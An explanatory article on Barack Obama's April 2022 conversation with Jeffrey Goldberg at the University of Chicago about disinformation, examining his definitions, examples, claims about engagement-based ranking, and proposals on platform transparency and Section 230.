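# Barack Obama's April 2022 conversation on disinformation at the University of Chicago

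## The April 2022 conference and the conversation with Jeffrey Goldberg

On 6 April 2022, former US president Barack Obama spoke with Jeffrey Goldberg, editor in chief of The Atlantic, before an audience at the University of Chicago. They discussed disinformation, by which Obama meant, roughly, falsehoods that people spread deliberately and for gain. He said that as president he had underestimated how vulnerable democracies were to it, that social media companies make money from anger and division, and that those companies should have to show outsiders how their products work.

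The Chicago conversation was an interview. Fifteen days later, on 21 April, Obama gave a separate, prepared address on technology and democracy at a Stanford University conference hosted by the university's Cyber Policy Center and the Obama Foundation (Stanford FSI, *Barack Obama Addresses the Intersection of Online Disinformation, Regulation and Democracy*).

The timing explains some of what the two men talked about. Russia had begun its full-scale invasion of Ukraine six weeks earlier. Fifteen months had passed since a crowd stormed the US Capitol in the false belief that Donald Trump had won the 2020 election, and Americans were still arguing about COVID-19 vaccines.

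### The conference

The conversation closed the first evening of "Disinformation and the Erosion of Democracy", a conference held from 6 to 8 April at the David Rubenstein Forum, on the university's Hyde Park campus. The Atlantic and the university's Institute of Politics organised it, and UChicago News reported that people could attend in person or watch a live stream. The University of Chicago Law School's notice, *Disinformation and the Erosion of Democracy* (2022), listed sessions on the roots of the problem, threats from new technology and possible policies. It also mentioned some discussion of what happens when people fight over the word "disinformation".

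The setting was friendly. Obama had once taught at the university, and David Axelrod, his former adviser and the chief strategist of his presidential campaigns, led the Institute of Politics, as The Atlantic's *How ‘Big Disinformation’ Can Overcome Its Skeptics* (2022) notes. Jeffrey Goldberg, who interviewed Obama, edited The Atlantic, which co-hosted the event and later published the text. This doesn't make the quotations less reliable, but Obama was not facing an opponent or anyone from the companies he criticised.

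The other main speakers over the three days included the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, the historian Anne Applebaum, the former US cybersecurity official Chris Krebs, Senator Amy Klobuchar, Representative Adam Kinzinger, and Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who had leaked internal company documents the year before.

Ressa and Applebaum spoke before Obama on the first evening. Ressa, who runs the news site Rappler, talked with Adrienne LaFrance of The Atlantic for an hour, according to the site. She argued that the platforms' algorithms have replaced journalists in deciding what reaches the public. She called the platforms "biased against facts", according to The Chicago Maroon, the university's student newspaper. Applebaum, in conversation with Axelrod, explained that Russian propagandists make a story look confirmed by setting up a network of fake or half-fake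 websites that repeat one another, so a reader who checks the story finds several sources for it.

The next two days of the conference covered some of Obama's topics in more detail, The Chicago Maroon reported in a second article. One panel discussed deepfakes, which are images or videos made with machine learning to imitate a real person. In another, the computer scientist Karrie Karahalios and the disinformation researcher Camille François said that algorithms select the posts and advertisements people see and sometimes determine whether they get loans. Geoffrey Stone, a Chicago law professor, warned against letting the government prosecute falsehood and asked the audience to imagine the Trump administration deciding what was false on social media. Klobuchar described a bill that would remove some of the platforms' legal protection for false medical claims during a health emergency. Proposals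 at the closing panel included more transparency, better education, antitrust law, and a minimum standard of product safety.

### The terms

Misinformation is false information, whether or not anyone intends to mislead. Someone who misreads a leaflet and passes on the wrong election date is spreading misinformation. If a campaign worker invents the wrong date to keep the other side's voters at home, that is disinformation. Obama made much the same distinction in Chicago, where he described misinformation as "wrong information", according to Axios' *Obama: "I underestimated" disinformation's threat to democracies* (2022). In earlier interviews, however, he also used "misinformation" for deliberate campaigns.

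A ranking algorithm is the software that selects and orders the posts each user of a social media platform sees. Platforms use one because most users follow far more accounts than they could ever read. Typically, the software uses records of past behaviour to estimate how likely a user is to click on, reply to or share each available post, combines those estimates into a score, and shows the highest-scoring posts first. Clicks, replies, shares and viewing time are together called engagement. Most large platforms depend on advertising, and users who stay longer see more advertisements, so companies have a direct financial reason to rank for engagement. Obama objected to the consequences of ranking this way if angry posts hold people's attention best. He used the phrase "product design", which covers the ranking algorithm and the other choices that engineers build into a platform.

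Microtargeting is the practice of paying to show an advertisement only to a narrow group, which the platform selects using personal data such as age, location or interests. People outside the group usually don't see the advertisement, so false claims in it are harder to notice and answer.

Section 230 is a 1996 US law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. If a user defames somebody on Facebook, the defamed person can sue the user but generally not Facebook. The law also protects a service that removes posts in good faith. Journalists covering the conference tended to describe one protection or the other, which was accurate but incomplete. The Chicago Maroon described the law as protecting companies from liability for users' speech, while *‘Birtherism’ to the ‘Big Lie’*, by the CNN reporters Merica and O’Sullivan, described it as letting companies moderate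 as they see fit.

Section 230's grant of immunity is part of the Communications Decency Act. In a discussion published by the free-speech organisation FIRE, a speaker traces the Act's name to the Exon Amendment, an attempt to impose broadcast-style indecency rules on the internet; Section 230 was a late amendment to the same telecommunications bill. The Supreme Court struck down the main indecency rules in 1997, but the immunity survived. Whether to keep it is disputed. The political scientist Stanger (2024), in *The First Amendment Meets the Virtual Public Square*, argues for outright repeal, which is further than Obama went in Chicago.

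The First Amendment protects freedom of speech and of the press from the government, but it does not bind private companies. Congress could not simply ban a false opinion about vaccines, but Facebook may delete one, and the person who wrote it has no constitutional claim against the company. Obama's remedies have to fit this division, because changes the platforms make voluntarily raise few constitutional questions, while those Congress compels may raise serious ones.

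### What Obama had said before

Obama had used the best-known line of the Chicago conversation more than five years earlier, in a January 2017 White House interview with George Stephanopoulos of ABC News, two weeks before he left office. The transcript, The American Presidency Project's *Interview with George Stephanopoulos of ABC News' "This Week"* (2017), shows that they spoke only minutes after the release of a declassified intelligence report on Russian interference in the 2016 election. Stephanopoulos reminded Obama that he had dismissed Mitt Romney's warning about Russia in 2012, and asked whether he had underestimated Vladimir Putin. Obama said he did not think so, but that he had underestimated how far misinformation and "cyber hacking" could now affect open societies and work their way into democratic practices.

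His explanation was that news travelled differently than it had ten or twenty years earlier, and that so many people distrusted mainstream news organisations that "everything's true and everything's false". This is close to what he told Goldberg in 2022 about the need for a baseline of facts, but his remedies in 2017 were different. He wanted more money and effort for cybersecurity, closer cooperation between government and private companies, and a public better able to recognise propaganda. He did not ask in that exchange for any change in how social media platforms work.

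Axios and others put the admission in their headlines in April 2022, but Obama had already made it in 2017. Its scope had changed since then. In 2017 he was answering a question about a foreign government's operation against an election. In Chicago he said he had "underestimated the degree to which democracies were as vulnerable to it", and the falsehoods he had in mind were largely American.

Obama turned to the platforms in November 2020, when he talked with Goldberg while promoting his memoir *A Promised Land*. He said social media companies liked to present themselves as something like a telephone company, a position he did not find "tenable". Unlike a telephone company, which connects whatever calls people make, a platform has a say in what reaches a wide audience. "They are making editorial choices, whether they've buried them in algorithms or not," Obama said, in the extract that Slashdot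 carried. On this view, a ranking algorithm automates the work of a magazine editor, and the company is responsible for the result. The comparison complicates the case for regulation, since the First Amendment protects a magazine's editorial choices from government. Obama pointed out that the amendment does not require private companies to give every view a platform, and he expected the answer to be some combination of government regulation and corporate practice.

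Obama thought the problem would get worse. People were already spreading conspiracy theories with text alone, and he asked Goldberg to imagine what they could do with video that made either of them appear to say anything. He said the technology was "pretty close".

In the same interview, Obama used the phrase "the single biggest threat to our democracy", but accounts differ on what he was calling the threat. Mediaite's *Obama Issues Dire Warning on Tech Giants Who ‘Turbocharged’ Online Disinformation* identified it as "the Internet" in its headline. *Obama says internet, social media are threat to democracy* (Kafka, 2020) described it as something the internet and social media had helped to create. When The Atlantic introduced the Chicago conversation seventeen months later, it wrote that Obama had been speaking of disinformation. Kafka's version and The Atlantic's are compatible, but Mediaite's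 headline fits badly with what Obama later said in Chicago, where he blamed social media for worsening divisions that it had not created.

Kafka added that Obama had been saying versions of this, in increasingly sharp terms, since leaving the White House, and that it was "not exactly clear" what he wanted anyone to do about it. That was fair in 2020, since a combination of regulation and corporate practice could mean many different things. Between then and the spring of 2022, according to Merica and O'Sullivan, Obama held meetings with academics, activists, technology executives and former regulators, and brought handwritten notes and questions to them. He read reports by the RAND Corporation and the Aspen Institute, both research organisations, and a study of partisan media by the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla. The Chicago conversation made this work public, when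 the Stanford speech was already scheduled.

### The course of the conversation and its records

Goldberg and Obama began with Ukraine, according to a Chicago Sun-Times report republished in Audacy's *Obama warns Chicago audience of ‘anger-based’ journalism and social media cashing in* (2022). Obama talked about Putin and about how complacent democracies had become since the end of the Cold War. He seems to have turned to disinformation when he said, in a sentence quoted by Axios, that what concerned him most when he thought back to the end of his presidency "probably has more to do with the topic here today". He then admitted that he had underestimated the danger.

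The conversation then covered the difference between disinformation and ordinary error, the falsehoods Obama had encountered as a candidate and as president, the platforms' business model, and what government might require of the platforms. Obama also took questions from the audience, and *Obama: Social media platforms’ pursuit of profits undermines democracy*, from the labour news site People's World, places a remark about Sarah Palin, the 2008 Republican vice-presidential candidate, in one of his answers. The press reports don't reliably show the order of topics between the opening and the audience questions, because the reporters grouped their quotations by theme. CyberScoop's *Obama says he underestimated the threats posed by disinformation* (2022), for example, puts the remarks on disinformation before those on Ukraine, although the evening opened with Ukraine.

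The Atlantic released the conversation the next day as a podcast episode and a written version. The episode, *Barack Obama on Disinformation and The Future of Democracy* (2022), appeared on Radio Atlantic and runs for 66 minutes and 32 seconds. The introduction to the written version is reproduced in *Obama: I Underestimated the Threat of Disinformation*, a post on the research blog beSpacific. The magazine states there that it "lightly edited" the conversation for clarity and concision. This is normal for a printed interview, but it makes the audio the better source wherever an argument depends on Obama's exact words.

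People's World reported that Obama spoke for the last hour and a half of a three-and-a-half-hour session, but the podcast is more than twenty minutes shorter than his reported speaking time. The Atlantic may have trimmed the audio, or the reporter may have rounded the figure or counted introductions and applause. The same article calls Goldberg the magazine's "co-editor", so not all of its details are precise. Until the difference is explained, a remark that a reporter heard in the room could be genuine even if it is not in the podcast.

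Press reports of Obama's words also differ slightly. Several outlets quote his doubt that democracies can win "the contest of ideas" without an agreed "baseline of facts". The Chicago Maroon prints only "the contest", and the CNN report has "a baseline of acts", plainly a typing error. Neither slip changes his meaning. A quotation is about as reliable as press reports can make it when several outlets that covered the event give the same words, as Axios and CyberScoop do for his admission that he had underestimated the danger.

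## What Obama said about falsehoods and the platforms that spread them

Obama told Goldberg that disinformation is "a systematic effort" to "promote false information" or "suppress true information" for political or financial gain, to get more power, or to harm "those you don't like", according to Axios. This definition excludes a single careless post and honest errors. "We get facts wrong, we say stuff wrong," he said, according to The Chicago Maroon, and he did not expect that to change soon.

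Obama's definition of disinformation is fairly broad because it includes suppression. A company that buried its own accurate research to protect sales would be engaged in disinformation even if it published nothing false. He also left out a condition found in many definitions, that the speaker knows the claim is false. He may have taken this for granted, but it matters for several of his examples, including the one about himself.

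### The birth claim, "death panels", the 2020 election and vaccines

The claim that Obama was born outside the United States, and so could not legally be president, fits the definition best. He told the audience that this "wasn't an example of people being misinformed" because there was "an agenda" behind it, Merica and O'Sullivan reported. He said opponents were already pushing the story during his Senate race in Illinois. In 2011 Donald Trump campaigned for Obama to release his long-form birth certificate, and the White House released it. Anyone who repeated the claim after that had access to the evidence against it, so the example would fit even a stricter definition that required the speaker to know the claim was false.

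Sarah Palin used the phrase "death panels" for a body that she said Obama's health law would create to decide whether older Americans deserved care. The law created no such body, but politicians repeated the false claim, and it served the campaign against the law. Some of those politicians probably believed it, and whether they were spreading disinformation depends on whether a speaker must know the claim is false, a condition missing from the definition.

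Obama's third example was the belief that the 2020 election was rigged. CyberScoop quoted him as saying that "roughly 40% of the country" appeared "convinced" of this. Polls from the time show a somewhat lower share. In a CNN (2022) survey of 1,527 adults that January and February, 37% said Joe Biden had not legitimately won enough votes, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. Swann (2022), in *No, most Americans don’t believe the 2020 election was fraudulent*, reviewed 14 surveys for the fact-checking site PolitiFact and found that the share had stayed around 35% since the election. It was as low as 29% in one December 2021 poll she reviewed.

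"Convinced" is the bigger overstatement. CNN asked the doubters whether there was solid evidence for their view or whether it was only a suspicion, and 39% of them chose suspicion. That leaves about 23% of all adults who thought the evidence was solid. The equivalent figure in January 2021 was also about 23%. Over the year, then, the group that believed in solid evidence barely changed in size, while the group that merely suspected something roughly doubled, from about 7% of adults to 14%. (CNN moved from telephone interviews to mostly web ones in between, which could account for part of the change.)

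These polls measure what people believe, but Obama's definition concerns the effort to make them believe it. Swann's review helps connect the two with a January 2021 Morning Consult survey, in which a majority of Republicans named Trump when asked what had led them to think the election was fraudulent. A defeated candidate who repeats a false claim about his loss after audits and recounts have gone against him is making a systematic effort for political gain.

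Vaccine refusal fits the term "disinformation" least well. Obama called the COVID-19 vaccine a "medical miracle" and pointed to the many Americans who had declined it. But people refuse vaccines for several reasons, including distrust of officials and honest fear of side effects, and in press reports of the Chicago conversation he does not identify a campaign behind the refusals. Two weeks later at Stanford, he said that around one in five Americans were refusing the vaccine because they falsely believed it would probably harm them. "People are dying because of misinformation," he said there, according to Platformer's *Obama rallies against disinformation*, using a word that was safer than "disinformation" by his own distinction.

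### The promise about health plans

One of Obama's own statements is the hardest case for the definition. While campaigning for his health law, the Affordable Care Act, he repeatedly told Americans that if they liked their health care plan, they could keep it. In the autumn of 2013, insurers sent cancellation letters to about 4 million people (Holan, 2013, *Lie of the Year*), less than 2% of the 262 million Americans with insurance. PolitiFact named the promise its Lie of the Year.

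The law tried to protect existing plans through a process called grandfathering, which let insurers keep selling old plans under strict rules. A plan that changed even slightly lost its protection. Kathleen Sebelius, Obama's health secretary, acknowledged in June 2010 that some plans would disappear, but Obama repeated the promise when he ran for re-election in 2012. PolitiFact counted 37 times he made it without a caveat. In 2009, for example, he told the American Medical Association that no one would take people's plans away, "no matter what". When the letters arrived, he first claimed that he had always limited the promise to plans that had not changed since the law passed, which PolitiFact rated "Pants on Fire", its lowest rating. Three days later he apologised.

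Goldberg and Obama discussed the episode in Chicago, in an exchange People's World described as jocular. Obama said that most people with private insurance had plans that met the law's standards and could keep them, while others had held "phony insurance" that paid out little or nothing. He conceded that the charge against him was "technically" true, since the law had regulated those insurers out of existence. He also argued that his promise had been "not a threat to democracy" and was different from lies about the 2020 election, because he had not meant it to subvert the democratic process. According to Merica and O'Sullivan, he classed it as "information that is inconvenient" and said he couldn't really complain when people criticised him for it.

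The factual defence covers only some of the cancellations. Holan described a 58-year-old woman in Washington, a supporter of the law, whose old plan does not sound phony. She lost it and faced paying $5,000 a year more for coverage that, as far as she could tell, added only maternity care and pediatric services.

In *A plague of media disinformation*, Tobin, who edits the Jewish News Syndicate, accused Obama of a double standard. He quoted Obama's Chicago definition of disinformation in full and called it "an apt characterization" of Obama's own approach to public policy. He cited the companion promise that people could keep their doctors and Obama's claims about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The health promise is a fair test, but the Iran example is weaker because it depends largely on predictions and on how to read the agreement.

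Tobin is right under the definition Obama gave. The promise was repeated 37 times without qualification, which amounts to a systematic effort. It was false, as Obama admitted in November 2013 when he said his wording "ended up not being accurate". It also had a political purpose, first to pass the law and then to win an election. Obama said his promise was different because it did not threaten democracy and was not intended to subvert it, but his definition includes neither condition.

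He could narrow the definition in two ways, but each has a drawback. If disinformation must be aimed at the democratic process, his promise would no longer count, but neither would "death panels", which was also a claim about what the health law would do. If the speaker must know that the claim is false, Obama can point to the grandfather clause as evidence that he meant to keep his word in 2009. That defense is much weaker for 2012, two years after his health secretary had said that some plans would disappear.

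The promise still differs from the stolen-election claim in its consequences and in how the speaker behaved once the facts were known. Obama withdrew the promise and apologised within weeks of the first letters, and it did not lead anyone to storm a public building. But a definition based on these differences would be quite unlike the one he gave.

### How he thought the problem arose

Obama thought the trouble had started before social media. He described a consensus on journalistic standards after the Second World War. Fox 32 Chicago's *Barack Obama sounds alarm on dangers of 'anger-based' journalism to Chicago audience* (2022) quotes him as saying that left and right "differ strongly on substance, but we agreed on process". According to People's World, he acknowledged that the period had also crowded out some voices, for instance during Joseph McCarthy's pursuit of supposed communists.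 He borrowed the phrase "truth decay" to describe the later erosion of standards for what people considered acceptable to assert in the press, and said, "That is all pre-social media."

Local newspapers also declined. They lost advertising to the internet, and investment funds bought many of the survivors and shrank them. Obama named Alden Global Capital, which had taken over the owner of the Chicago Tribune. He argued that people without a local paper turned to national outlets that appealed to grievance, or to websites that presented extremism as news. He said falsehoods "spread and accelerate[d]" when social media arrived, and he dated the acceleration to his second term, which began in 2013. He also gave users part of the blame, citing a "demand for crazy on the internet" that he expected to persist however government regulated the companies.

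His examples fit this order of events reasonably well. The birth claim circulated before most Americans used social media, and Trump promoted it on Fox in 2011. Respondents to Morning Consult's poll traced their doubts about the 2020 election to a president, who would have had an audience on any medium.

Two critics thought he had still given disinformation too large a role. The New York Sun's *Barack Obama’s Disinformation Campaign* blamed "a press and politics that has said goodbye to the old standards". This is close to the first step of Obama's account, except that the editorial was about the New York Times and its coverage of Trump. The writer Matthew Yglesias, whom Platformer quoted, called talk of disinformation "a self-exculpatory cope" for Democrats, who he said found it easier to regard less-educated voters as misinformed than to appeal to their values. Yglesias's point is about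 elections, and Obama could accept it without changing what he said about platforms. But it weakens any suggestion that better information alone would win those voters over.

### How ranking could make money from anger

Obama accused the companies of having a "product design [that] monetizes anger, resentment, conflict, division". According to HuffPost, he added that this could lead to violence, and not only in "some far-off place" such as Myanmar, where the Rohingya minority had been the victims.

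A ranking algorithm could produce this result without anyone at the company wanting it. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement for each post, including replying, reposting and lingering on it for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). As an invented example, suppose a platform scores each post by adding the chance of a like to ten times the chance of a reply. A calm post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.2. An angry post with a 6% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply scores 0.46, so it ranks higher, even though fewer people like it.

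More users then see the angry post and argue underneath it. The software uses their replies to predict that similar posts will do well. Arguing users also stay longer, which brings in advertising money. People who write posts notice which ones reach a large audience, and some write more in the same style.

Obama's charge holds only if ranking shows users more angry content than they would otherwise see and the company earns more as a result. His wider worry about democracy is justified only if that content also changes what people think of one another. Researchers have tested all three claims, with different results.

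### What the experiments found

The largest early experiments tested how feed algorithms affect attitudes. During the 2020 election, academics working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, changed the feeds of consenting users. Some users got posts in chronological order instead of ranked by predicted engagement. Other experiments removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from politically like-minded sources. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarization. This counts against a simple version of Obama's story, in which the algorithm makes people hate each other and switching it off makes them stop. But as Milli and colleagues point out, the experiments could not capture how an algorithm changes what people write, since everybody outside the experiment was still posting for the old feed.

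In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users and collected, for each, the first ten tweets the engagement algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The users rated all of them in random order, without being told which list a tweet came from. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the most recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of the ratings). Among political tweets, the gap was 0.75. The algorithm's tweets also showed more hostility to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24.

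When asked whether they wanted to see more tweets like the ones shown, users rated the algorithm's political tweets lower than the chronological ones, even though Twitter's internal tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. This is good evidence for the first half of Obama's charge, at least for Twitter in early 2023. It is less clear how to fix the problem. When the researchers re-sorted the tweets by what users said they wanted, anger, partisanship and hostility all fell. But partisanship and hostility fell almost entirely because the new list had fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

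*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that re-sorted their feeds in the summer of 2024. A language model flagged political posts that showed at least four of eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democratic norms. After three days with normal feeds, some participants spent a week with flagged posts moved far down their feeds, and others spent it with extra flagged posts added. Control groups saw no change.

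Users who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers compare each shift to about three years of the long-term change in American partisan feeling. The estimates are imprecise, with a range of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the first. Anger reported while scrolling moved about five points out of 100 in the expected direction, but the researchers found no significant effect on emotions in the survey after the experiment.

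Their engagement results do not fit well with Obama's view that anger keeps people on platforms. Hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate ones, and re-sorting the feed had no statistically significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. If anger kept people on X, removing it should have reduced engagement. However, the sample may have been too small to detect an effect. Users who saw extra hostile posts reposted 1.07% of what they saw, against 0.52% in the control group, and a real difference of that size would matter to a platform.

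*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) was a much larger and longer test. The researchers assigned 9,386 people to normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X, for up to six months around the 2024 election. One ranking raised posts that showed curiosity or compassion and lowered insulting ones. Another added articles from credible news organisations. Taken together, the five rankings reduced polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, which included narrowing the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other party by about 1.5 degrees. The effect is small, but the researchers could change feeds only on desktop computers, and they expect a larger effect if a platform changed everyone's feed. They found no effect on support for partisan violence, the outcome Obama feared most, though surveys of American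 volunteers provide little evidence about Myanmar.

Under the new rankings, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. So a less divisive feed need not be less profitable, at least on X. But time spent is only a rough stand-in for revenue, and some of the rankings added material as well as demoting hostile posts, so the experiment does not isolate anger's effect on revenue. Stray and colleagues also cite an earlier field experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and others, which found that toxic content attracts more engagement.

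The evidence therefore supports Obama's claim that ranking for engagement can favour anger. It is mixed on whether companies depend on that anger for their profits. The measured effects on how Americans feel about each other are small but not zero, although the 2020 experiments had seemed to suggest no effect. Even a small shift in each user could matter across hundreds of millions of people.

### Anger without falsehood

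A platform could also profit from anger even if everything in its feed were true, since an accurate report of a crime or a real quotation from an obnoxious politician can make people as angry as an invented one. "Disinformation" may therefore be the wrong name for the problem Obama described.

The experiments give this objection some support, because they mainly measured anger, hostility and polarization, and none of the three teams sorted posts by whether they were true. Stray and colleagues chose to add constructive posts partly because the evidence they review suggests that most users rarely encounter misleading or untrustworthy material. If they are right, a platform could remove every false post and most users would still see about as much anger in their feeds.

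Obama could answer that angry people are more likely to believe bad things about their opponents, so a feed that rewards anger also helps liars. That is plausible, but these experiments did not test how anger affects belief. The objection is strongest against the phrase "monetizes anger", which describes a fault in product design that fact-checkers cannot fix. It is weak against Obama's political examples, such as the claim that the 2020 election was stolen, which would be just as false in a feed sorted by time.

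## What Obama wanted from platforms and government

The Chicago Maroon reported that Obama described himself as "close to a First Amendment absolutist". Goldberg asked how someone with that view would regulate what algorithms favour. Obama answered in general terms, proposing a mix of regulation and industry norms that would still let the platforms make money. He did not want the government to judge individual posts. "We don't want to be policing everything that's said on the Internet," he said. He was more interested in product design, which affects how many people each post reaches. But regulating design is hard to separate from regulating speech, since any rule about ranking also changes which lawful posts people see.

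The Stanford speech covered much of the same ground in more detail (Hendrix, 2022, *Transcript*). Obama raised the possibility of a higher "standard of care" for advertising, and he cited the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bipartisan Senate bill, and the European Union's Digital Services Act as examples of the scrutiny he wanted. Fortune (2022) complained that he "didn't exactly endorse either", which is literally true, though he clearly approved of both.

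At Stanford he also warned that AI would make disinformation more sophisticated. Press reports of the Chicago conversation do not quote him on AI. He used similar free-speech language in a 2023 interview with the podcast Decoder that also covered AI and was reposted by AIPressRoom.

### Inspecting product design

Obama said Twitter, Facebook and YouTube "appear to have some insight" into what tends to prompt insurrectionists, white supremacists and bullies, but had not been forthcoming about "what their product designs are", according to Audacy. He dismissed claims of trade secrecy with an analogy to meat inspection. He admitted he didn't know exactly how inspections worked, but said a company with a proprietary way to keep its meat clean could "take it up with the meat inspector", Merica and O'Sullivan reported.

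An inspector would not learn very much from reading the code. It might show how much weight a platform gives to replies, but not how often the replies are angry or how much money they bring in. To learn that, the inspector would need records of what users saw and the results of the tests in which companies try a new feed on some users and compare them with the rest. At Stanford, Obama said that even the people who build these algorithms sometimes aren't sure what they will do.

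This kind of access could settle questions that outside researchers have struggled to answer. For example, the team that re-sorted X feeds in 2024 could measure engagement but not revenue. X could run the same test on millions of people and check the effect on its revenue.

The comparison with meat inspection is weaker on enforcement. A meat inspector applies a legal standard and can keep contaminated meat off the market. No such standard exists for anger in a feed, and if Congress wrote one, it would restrict lawful speech. Obama's inspector could examine platforms and report on them, but probably could not order many changes.

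Trade secrecy is a fairly weak objection to disclosure. Obama answered it better at Stanford, where he said that a meat company need not reveal its technique to the world but must tell the inspector. Keller (2022), a legal scholar at Stanford who had worked on transparency reporting at Google, took a similar position in *Statement of Daphne Keller*, before a Senate subcommittee a month after the Chicago conversation. She did not think trade secrets should necessarily prevent disclosure to researchers with strict duties of confidentiality, but she pointed out that academics often take jobs in the industries they have studied.

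Keller's list of difficulties with transparency laws carries more weight because she strongly supported such laws. Spammers and propagandists could use details of a ranking system to game it. To check how fairly a platform removes posts, researchers need to see the removed posts, but some contain intimate photographs or disclose a named person's illness. Taking out people's names doesn't always protect their privacy. In the 1990s, the researcher Latanya Sweeney used supposedly anonymous data to identify the health records of the governor of Massachusetts. Smaller companies would also find compliance harder to afford. Facebook's reported annual spending on safety and security, $3.7 billion, was almost as much as Snap's entire revenue.

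The First Amendment is a bigger obstacle because a news feed, unlike meat, is arguably speech. In 2019 a federal appeals court struck down Maryland's disclosure rules for online campaign advertisements, partly because they compelled speech. Keller also worried that officials could use neutral-looking disclosure rules to influence what platforms allow, and compared this to the Texas attorney general's sweeping demands for information from Twitter.

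The best reply is probably to keep politicians at a distance. An expert agency could set the rules within limits fixed by Congress, and independent researchers could do most of the analysis. This would reduce the danger but not remove it, because someone in government would still have to approve the researchers or write the rules for choosing them.

### Inspection in American and European law

The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act would create roughly this arrangement. Tech Policy Press' *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act Reintroduced in Senate* dates the first draft to 2021 and the formal introduction to 2022. The latest version, S. 3292, went to the Senate Commerce Committee on 1 December 2025, according to U.S. Congress' *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2025).

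Senator Chris Coons' press release *Senators Coons, Cassidy, introduce bipartisan bill to boost social media transparency* (2026) describes a bill under which researchers would send proposals to the National Science Foundation. If it approved a project, platforms would have to make the research possible under strict privacy protections. They would also have to publish a library of advertisements, statistics about moderation, real-time data on viral posts and descriptions of their ranking algorithms. The bill would also protect researchers from lawsuits when they automatically collect public posts, provided they follow privacy rules.

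Coons, a Democrat, has two Republican cosponsors for the bill, but the legislative tracker PolicyRisk shows no roll-call vote on it. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

The European Union already has a law that lets regulators examine platforms' algorithms, the Digital Services Act. Negotiators had not quite finished it when Obama mentioned it at Stanford, and it became law later in 2022. The Act requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their ranking algorithms, which it calls recommender systems. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, give approved researchers access to data, and explain their algorithms to regulators on request. The European Commission can inspect these larger platforms' premises.

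The Commission has used some of these powers. In January 2025 it demanded internal documents about X's recommender system. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to obtain public data. Two months later it fined X €120 million for obstructing researchers, for problems with its advertising library, and for the misleading design of its paid blue checkmarks. These steps concern disclosure and deception, which is close to what Obama asked for. None of them required a platform to show people less anger, and they don't show that inspection improves what people see.

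An American law that ordered changes to a feed would have to be consistent with the Supreme Court's reasoning in Moody v. NetChoice, decided in July 2024. Florida and Texas had tried to limit how large platforms remove or demote posts. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts for fuller analysis, but the majority explained that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts under its own content standards. It did not decide whether the same is true of feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave. It told the lower courts to ask whether requiring platforms to explain their moderation decisions burdens expression too heavily.

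Obama's descriptions of the platforms have different legal implications. In Chicago, as in 2020, he said they make "editorial choices", according to People's World. That description supports their claim to First Amendment protection. But if a feed just gives people whatever keeps them angry and scrolling, without the platform judging what they ought to read, it resembles the kind of feed whose protection the Court left undecided. Most large platforms rank posts by predicted engagement and also demote those that break their rules, so it is hard to say how a court would treat them.

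Congress has made more progress on design rules for children. A Senate committee unanimously approved the Kids Online Safety Act in August 2026, and the House has passed its own bill (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*).

### Section 230 and targeted advertising

Obama told the Chicago audience that he was not for "entirely eliminating" Section 230, but he questioned whether its protection was fair for "paid advertising that is microtargeting certain groups". There is a reasonable case for treating advertisements differently from ordinary posts. A platform may never have looked at an ordinary post, but it takes money for an advertisement, usually checks it against its own rules, and delivers it to the audience the advertiser has chosen.

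Suppose someone pays Facebook to tell 5,000 pensioners in one town that a local doctor is a fraud. If Congress removed platforms' legal protection for targeted advertisements, the doctor could sue Facebook as well as the advertiser, so Facebook would have a reason to check such claims before running them. The doctor would still have to prove defamation. If the advertisement said instead that the last election was rigged, usually nobody could sue, because American law does not generally prohibit false statements of that kind. Obama's change would therefore cover fraud, defamation and some discriminatory advertising, but not most of the political falsehoods he complained about.

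*Obama’s Proposed Section 230 Reforms Would Have Unintended Consequences*, by the technology policy think tank ITIF, argued that without Section 230, which lets companies get frivolous lawsuits dismissed, companies would spend more on litigation and probably pass the cost on to users. Poorer users would suffer most, since targeted advertising pays for services they get free. ITIF also argued that targeted advertising has little to do with the kinds of speech on social networks.

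ITIF, responding to the Stanford speech, described a plan to strip immunity from companies that use targeted advertising. Obama had questioned only the immunity for the advertisements themselves, so Facebook could keep its immunity for everything its users post for free. That narrower change would mean fewer lawsuits, and Facebook could charge advertisers for the extra checking. Small campaigns might still suffer if platforms decided their advertisements weren't worth the legal risk.

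Casey Newton of Platformer, who saw Obama at both events, wished he had explained how changes to Section 230 would survive First Amendment scrutiny. Congress created Section 230's immunity and can withdraw it, but a law that withdrew it only for certain opinions would be highly vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. A rule for all paid, targeted advertisements would be less vulnerable because it would apply regardless of their content.

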